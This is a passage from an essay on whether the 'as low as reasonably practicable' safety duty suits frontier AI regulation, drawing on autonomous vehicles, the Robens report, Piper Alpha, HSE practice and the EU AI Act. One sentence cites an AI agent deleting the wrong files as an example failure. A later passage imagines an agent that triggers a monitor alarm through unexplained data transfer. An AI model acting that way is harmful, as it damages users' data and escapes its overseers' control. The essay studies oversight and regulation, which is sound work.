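An autonomous vehicle that is as safe as a good driver may not satisfy the public either. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers.

Parliament did use a standard of reasonable practicability for cars handing control back to a person. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, the rules must secure "as far as reasonably practicable" that the person can notice the request and has enough time to respond. There is no human driver to compare the car with here, which may be why a flexible standard suited it better. The wider scheme is not yet in operation. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second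 half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

Australia's present laws assume that a human driver is responsible for every vehicle. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* explains that the planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law will instead make a certified corporation responsible for each driving system throughout its working life, under the supervision of a new regulator. The aim is to give responsibility to whoever can keep the system safe after the car is sold. The corporation will have a general safety duty, supported by more detailed duties, fixed requirements and reporting obligations, according to the National Transport Commission's *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road*.

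In April 2025, HSF Kramer expected the law to take effect in 2026 (*Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia*, 2025), but the department was still developing it after the United Nations forum on vehicle rules agreed on its new regulation in June 2026. If lawmakers limit the duty to what is reasonably practicable, as they did for railways and workplaces, it will resemble SFAIRP. Australia will also adopt the United Nations regulation as its technical standard, so a company's vehicles would have to match a competent and careful driver, and the company would then have to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

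That combination would correct the main weakness of each test, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI. One can compare a model's medical advice with a careful doctor's, but no human answers millions of people at once, so there is no obvious benchmark for the harm a general-purpose model might do across all its uses.

### Applying critical-systems engineering to AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have both worked on the safety of critical software for decades, compared AI safety practice with the way engineers develop systems such as aircraft flight controls. They outline an eight-step process. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then write a specification, build and verify the system, and make the case that all of this is enough.

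Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult, because engineers do not understand in detail how a trained model works. A general-purpose model also makes the first five steps difficult, because its developer does not know where people will use it. A company that builds a product on the model knows the setting but not the model. An ALARP assessment requires knowledge of both, so neither company can easily carry out the assessment alone.

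Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual ways of evaluating AI, such as random testing and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), give "very low confidence". They also argue that developers cannot make an everyday system fit for a critical role by trying harder with the same methods. Going from one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours to one in a billion hours would mean halving the failure rate about 17 times, and each halving would probably cost more than the one before.

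A developer that applies ALARP one safeguard at a time could therefore stop improving a system while its failure rate is still far too high for its intended use, without ever considering a different design. Menon and colleagues recommend judging complete designs, which would let the developer consider an alternative if somebody proposed one.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put a simple, well-understood guard around a component that nobody can fully verify. If an AI model controlled the valves in a chemical plant, for example, a short conventional program could block any command that would take the pressure above a safe limit. Engineers could verify the guard thoroughly without understanding the model, and could estimate the guard's benefit from how often it and its sensors fail, so ALARP would work well for this part of the problem.

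A pressure guard works because the safe range of pressures is known and easy to measure. A guard for a model that gives open-ended advice would have to recognise harmful advice, so it would probably need to be another AI model, which would share many of the same weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to study representative uses in detail as well as worst cases. They also want designs that allow for recovery, since a developer that can detect harm early and withdraw a model has more room for error than one that has published its weights.

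Some systems will still need more reliability than anyone can demonstrate before release. Littlewood and Strigini suggest either keeping these systems out of service or openly setting a lower reliability requirement, at least for their early years. They regard the second choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

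## Goal-setting regulation as a defence of flexible duties

Defenders of ALARP can accept that many AI risks can't be measured and still prefer a flexible duty to fixed rules. A rule has to name a safeguard, and the right safeguard for an AI model may change before the rule takes effect. A duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable requires different safeguards as the technology changes, without Parliament having to rewrite it. Most British safety law has worked this way since 1974. Lawyers call it goal-setting regulation because the law states the result and leaves duty holders to choose the means.

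### The Robens report

The idea comes from a committee that the government appointed in 1970 to review safety at work. Its chairman, Lord Robens, also ran the National Coal Board, which had lost *Edwards* two decades earlier. In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually called the Robens report, the committee complained that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them, and officials added more every year.

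Many of the rules were out of date. The regulations for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants, and another set still covered cutting files by hand. New regulations under the Factories Act took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. At the average speed, an AI rule that officials began drafting in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would become law in December 2026.

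The rules also left gaps, because each applied only to certain kinds of workplace. About five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools, hospitals and airports. At Dudgeons Wharf in London, where workers were demolishing old oil tanks, an inspector could not tell whether the factory rules or the construction rules applied. Nobody had settled the question two weeks later, when an explosion led to a public inquiry. The committee thought officials should have been asking which experts could best advise the site, though it did not blame the explosion on the confusion.

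More rules of the same kind would not have addressed most accidents. In 1966, inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. They attributed only 50 to clear breaches of the regulations. Most of the accidents involved working habits, untidy sites and human error.

The committee therefore wanted a single Act that stated everyone's general duties, with fewer regulations and more codes of practice, which experts could revise quickly. It put the main responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It thought people would not accept that responsibility while they regarded safety as a set of rules that inspectors imposed from outside.

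The Robens report accepted specific rules in some cases. Accidents on power presses, which often caused amputations, fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after the government introduced regulations for the presses. The committee suggested choosing between a regulation and a code by asking whether the problem could be described precisely and was likely to stay the same, whether the same was true of the remedy, and whether a satisfactory code existed or could be written quickly.

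For most dangers from frontier AI, the answer to the first two questions is no, which counts against a fixed rule. But the answer to the third is usually also no. The committee offered codes of practice as the main alternative to detailed regulations, so its argument gives less support to a general duty without codes or detailed regulations.

### How the 1974 Act carried this out

The 1974 Act put most of this plan into law. Besides the general duties, it allows ministers to make regulations and HSE to approve codes of practice. A company may depart from an approved code, but a criminal court will then find it in breach unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Inspectors can serve an improvement notice, which orders a company to correct a breach by a deadline, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity. Trade unions can appoint safety representatives,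 whom the employer must consult.

The general duties soon proved insufficient for the most dangerous sites. In June 1974, a few weeks before the Act became law, an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough and killed 28 workers. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, describe how an expert committee then proposed that regulators identify the sites where a major accident could happen, require measures to prevent one, and limit the damage if prevention failed. This plan strongly influenced European law on major hazards, which Britain implemented through the COMAH regulations. Chemical companies have had to reduce their risks so far as is reasonably practicable since 1974, and Rushton and Finch think COMAH added little to that duty except that companies must show their reasoning to a regulator. Requiring the same of frontier AI companies would be a large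 change.

### Piper Alpha

The flexible approach reached the North Sea only after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the oil platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented his findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found communication failures and weak management behind the first explosion, and thought the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

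The 1974 Act had formally applied offshore since 1977. But according to The Independent, the Department of Energy kept relying on narrow rules made under a 1971 Act, and Cullen concluded that its approach had held back offshore safety by "many years". Defenders of flexible duties can fairly cite this as evidence against prescriptive rules, but it is also evidence that a general duty may achieve little when the regulator does not use it.

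The regulator was short of people too. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Wakeham replied that the department had doubled its inspectors to 60 since 1980. He admitted that it had struggled to recruit them because other employers wanted the same skills, and said it had raised their pay by 23%. A regulator of frontier AI would face the same competition from the companies it regulated.

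Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them. Most of the new regulations would set goals, though he expected to keep some detailed ones. Each operator would write a safety case, and a new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The operator would audit its own safety management, and the regulator would check the audits. HSE would take over from the Department of Energy and have a specialist inspectorate. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports that operators finished implementing the safety case system in November 1995.

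Cullen gave operators more freedom over their methods but placed them under closer supervision. An AI developer that cites the North Sea as a model for flexible duties would have to accept that supervision too, including a regulator that could refuse to let it start.

### Does the duty already cover AI?

HSE thinks its law does not need rewriting for AI. In a statement dated 31 December 2025, HSE says that most of the legislation it enforces sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, and therefore applies "regardless of the technology being used". In *How HSE regulates*, HSE adds that this gives innovators and investors a stable legal framework.

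HSE's *Innovation in regulation*, published in 2017, gives an example of how prescriptive rules can hinder innovation. The gas company SGN wanted to supply homes around Oban with gas outside the range that a 1996 regulation allowed. If this proved safe, the industry expected to save a lot of money on adjusting imported gas. HSE had to grant an exemption before SGN could run even a 12-month trial. An AI rule that required a particular filter or test could block a better one in the same way, although a regulator can make exceptions, as HSE did here.

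HSE's claim is sound as a statement of law, within its limits. A warehouse operator that buys an AI-controlled robot has a duty to control its risks from the first day, even if no official has considered such a machine. A list of approved robots could not impose that duty, because it would cover only machines that officials had already considered.

However, in its statement HSE describes its role as covering AI in the workplaces it regulates and in machinery and other products for use at work, and does not claim a general role in supervising frontier models. A prosecutor might still try to use section 3, which protects the public, against a developer.

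A duty can also apply to a new technology without specifying what to do about it. HSE is helping to write international standards and hopes that benchmarks for using AI will develop until AI risk "is no longer novel". Until then, employers know they must do what is reasonably practicable but have few examples of what that involves.

Writing those standards may be harder for AI than for older products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI tests with crash tests for cars. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for an AI model, so a good score on one set of questions does not rule out very bad behaviour on others. HSE uses "benchmarks" more broadly, and a standard could also cover access controls and staff training, for example, but the objection applies to any part that treats a test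 score as proof of safety.

### Reasonableness in the EU AI Act

In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino recommend ALARP as a compromise for the Act and base much of their case on medical devices. European law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and from 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard that treated this requirement as similar to ALARP. Manufacturers were no longer supposed to consider cost at all. The bodies that certified devices reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

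A strict rule had therefore encouraged companies to hide the calculation from regulators, whereas a test of reasonableness would require them to show it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want developers to consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of a precaution, and how much the precaution would reduce the system's usefulness. They compare this with setting speed limits, since a limit of 5 km/h would save lives but make cars almost useless.

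They accept that developers have a commercial interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. They respond that the law should make clear that cost and risk do not carry equal weight, and that doubts count in favour of precaution, much as HSE's rules for uncertain hazards do. They also argue that regulators, with help from the people a system might affect, should publish guidance on how much risk is acceptable. A system could still be judged unacceptable after its developer had done everything possible to reduce the risk, if the remaining risk was too high for its benefits.

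The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The Act uses this wording, which the European Parliament had preferred, instead of ALARP.

### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make a related argument without discussing ALARP. They think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating by race through postcode if the two are closely linked, and might prevent the developer from checking whether it does. They prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash. Each company would have to write a plan for finding and reducing its own risks, follow it, record the results, and revise the plan as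 it learned more.

More dangerous systems would need more demanding plans. A film recommendation system might need little or nothing. A general-purpose model would need broader checks, and one with a bad record might need more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of its plan. Coglianese and Crum would also keep some fixed rules where the problem and the remedy are clear. One such rule might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

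Coglianese and Crum support this with results from other fields. Toxic emissions fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent pollution, and foodborne illness declined after food producers had to write safety plans. Those regulators could measure the emissions and count the illnesses, which made it easier to tell whether the plans worked. Coglianese and Crum also warn that companies may comply only as a ritual, as Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case. They therefore want regulators or other outsiders to audit the plans.

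Management-based regulation does not by itself determine how much safety is enough. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 in 10,000 conversations. It records the problem, considers a £50,000 repair, and decides against it. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its plan might find nothing wrong. Under ALARP, the developer would also have to show that the £50,000 cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm. The two approaches therefore work better together, with ALARP setting the standard and audits showing whether the developer has met it.

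### What a flexible duty depends on

Robens-style law relies on several supports outside the duty itself. The table compares those for British workplaces with what exists for frontier AI.

| Support | British workplaces | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert inspectors | HSE and local authorities can enter premises and stop dangerous work | Public institutes test some models, and the European Commission has legal powers over general-purpose models |
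| Worker involvement | Safety representatives have rights to inspect and to be heard | California protects staff who report catastrophic dangers |
| Published good practice | Approved codes, official guidance and technical standards | A voluntary EU code and the companies' own frameworks |
| Accident data | Employers must report deaths, serious injuries and some near misses | California requires reports of critical incidents, but most databases rely on volunteers |
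| Prosecution | Unlimited fines for companies and prison for individuals | Fines for breaking particular laws, but no general ALARP duty to enforce |

Frontier AI has the beginnings of all five, but they are weaker and belong to different legal systems. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise to examine a model but cannot order its developer to change it. The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, under AI Act powers that came into force in August 2026. But it enforces the Act's own requirements, which do not include ALARP.

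Inspection could be easier for frontier AI than for ordinary workplaces. The Robens report rejected visiting every workplace much more often because Britain had hundreds of thousands of them. Only a dozen or so companies build frontier models, and a regulator could assign a team to each. One of the committee's main reasons for relying on self-regulation therefore doesn't apply to frontier AI.

Worker involvement will probably help less. A miner who reported a loose roof was protecting himself, and an offshore worker depends on the fire pumps working. Staff at an AI company may understand its models better than any inspector, but most of the people at risk don't work there. Many staff also own shares in the company, so a delayed release could cost them money.

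Accident data could improve quickly if governments required reporting. Coglianese and Crum point to the American aviation regulator's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots, and suggest a compulsory central system for AI. It would collect reports of frequent, minor failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but would provide little direct evidence about catastrophes.

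Prosecution matters because a company may otherwise treat a vague duty as optional. But the Robens report found prosecution a slow way to correct known dangers, and recommended reserving it for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. The Piper Alpha case supports these doubts about prosecution. A worker died on the platform in 1987 after the permit-to-work system broke down, and a court fined Occidental. Wakeham's department identified possible failings in the same system as one element of the 1988 disaster.

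The most serious gap is the lack of published good practice, because inspectors, courts and auditors need a standard to compare a company with. If the companies write it themselves, the standard may follow their commercial interests. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* gives an example from 2023, when Google announced that, to compete with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept.

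### Hopkins and Steinzor on the limits of flexibility

Andrew Hopkins, the Australian sociologist whose view of ALARP Robinson repeated, argued in a 2011 paper in *Safety Science* that hazardous industries need rules as well as risk management. A duty to manage risk gives very little guidance to someone who has to decide on the spot, so companies need to turn their risk assessments into rules that staff can follow. Hopkins applied the same argument to design and investment decisions, where he thought regulators should sometimes impose technical rules. His cases included Buncefield and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, both in 2005.

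When a monitor raises an alarm at three in the morning, the engineer who can suspend the AI agent gets little help from an instruction to do whatever is reasonably practicable. A rule to suspend the agent after any unexplained data transfer, and to restart it only with a manager's approval, is much more useful. The company can change the rule the next month if it causes too many interruptions. Flexible law and fixed rules are compatible here because the law lets the company write the rule and holds it responsible for whether the rule works.

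Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, raised a different objection the same year in an environmental law review article. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, some people proposed that the United States adopt British-style safety cases. Steinzor opposed this because she doubted that American regulators had the resources to examine a detailed safety case for each installation. She also objected that the British system kept these documents confidential.

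Both points apply to frontier AI, where a developer may have good reasons to keep parts of its safety case private. The public would then depend on a regulator to read the full version and challenge it. Steinzor asks whether a country can copy the duty without the institutions that support it. Several of those institutions would be missing if a developer adopted ALARP voluntarily.

### Has goal-setting law made work safer?

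British workplaces have become much safer since 1974. According to HSE's statistics, 651 employees died in workplace accidents that year, or about 2.9 per 100,000. In 2024/25, 124 workers died in such accidents, or about 0.4 per 100,000, although the later figure also includes self-employed people. The rate fell by about 4% a year on average.

But the death rate had been falling for decades under the old rules. The Robens report gives an average of 17.5 deaths a year for every 100,000 factory workers in the first decade of the twentieth century and 4.5 in the 1960s, a fall of about 2% a year. The committee credited rising public expectations, better technology and better medical care, which makes some once-fatal injuries survivable. All of these continued after 1974. In the Act's favour, the committee found no clear trend in deaths during the 1960s and feared that progress had stopped, and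 the long-term decline was faster after the Act than before it.

The economy also changed. In about 1970, mines and quarries employed some 345,000 people, and Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015. Many factories closed too, while safer office jobs multiplied. Suppose a country has 20 million workers, half in industry with 5 deaths a year for every 100,000 people and half in offices with 0.5. It will have 500 deaths in industry and 50 in offices. If industry's share of the workforce then falls from a half to a fifth, the total becomes

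4,000,000 × 5/100,000 + 16,000,000 × 0.5/100,000 = 200 + 80 = 280

Deaths have fallen by almost half, although no workplace has become safer. To isolate the Act's effect, a researcher would need to know what would have happened in each industry under the old law, and no similar country kept exactly that law for comparison.

Counts of accidental deaths also leave out slower harms. The British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system* reports that 14,000 people a year still die of work-related lung disease, more than a hundred times as many as die in accidents. Many of these deaths result from exposure decades ago, so they do not measure how well the law works now. But they show that a country can have an excellent accident record while a larger harm develops unnoticed. If AI gradually weakened people's judgement or mental health, incident reports might similarly miss it.

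The figures are weaker still as evidence about disasters. Most fatal accidents at work kill one person, for example in a fall or when a vehicle hits them, but Piper Alpha killed more people in one night than died in all the work accidents HSE counted in 2024/25. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* finds that major disasters have pushed up the North Sea's death statistics, and calls the safety case rules a major step in the right direction that left gaps. A few decades without another Piper Alpha are encouraging, but disasters on that scale were also rare before the rules changed.

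Offshore Engineer reported a survey in which 76% of oil and gas respondents thought goal-setting regulation was the most effective way to improve safety. These respondents have direct experience of it, but they also benefit from the freedom it gives their companies. Opinion about the wider system is less uniform. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* records that some people consider the system's effects transformational, while others have called the philosophy behind it naive and misconceived.

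The record makes it hard to argue that flexible duties are dangerous in ordinary workplaces. But it does not show that these duties caused the improvement, and it provides little evidence about how well they would prevent a rare catastrophe.

### Where HSE keeps fixed rules and prior consent

The British system has always combined flexible duties with stricter controls. In *Innovation in regulation*, HSE claimed that reforms had removed the "final layers of prescriptive legislation", but the same document describes the fixed limits on gas that required SGN to seek an exemption. HSE now gives a more accurate account, explaining that regulations set goals "wherever possible", with two exceptions. The law imposes specific requirements for some activities and substances that could cause greater harm, and companies need HSE's consent before starting some high-risk work that particularly concerns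 society.

Both exceptions would suit parts of frontier AI. A regulator could prescribe the established safeguards against theft of a model, such as encryption. Rushton and Finch observe that regulators use prescription where they want no doubt about which practices are good enough, and that a company cannot then argue that the required measure goes beyond ALARP. The public would lose very little if developers could no longer claim that encryption was too expensive.

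Nobody can list in advance every safeguard a new model will need, so fixed rules cannot cover them all. Requiring prior consent would let a regulator insist on seeing the developer's reasoning before work begins. This requirement could apply before a large training run and again before release. The developer would still choose its own safeguards and defend them under ALARP.

The regulator would have to decide which models needed its consent. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to apply but, like the old factory rules, could become outdated as training methods improved. A threshold based on a model's abilities would reflect the danger more directly, but the developer might not know those abilities until it had finished training, whereas HSE can tell when a company is about to open an offshore platform. An AI regulator would need both kinds of threshold, and would have to revise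 them far more often than Parliament revised the factory laws.
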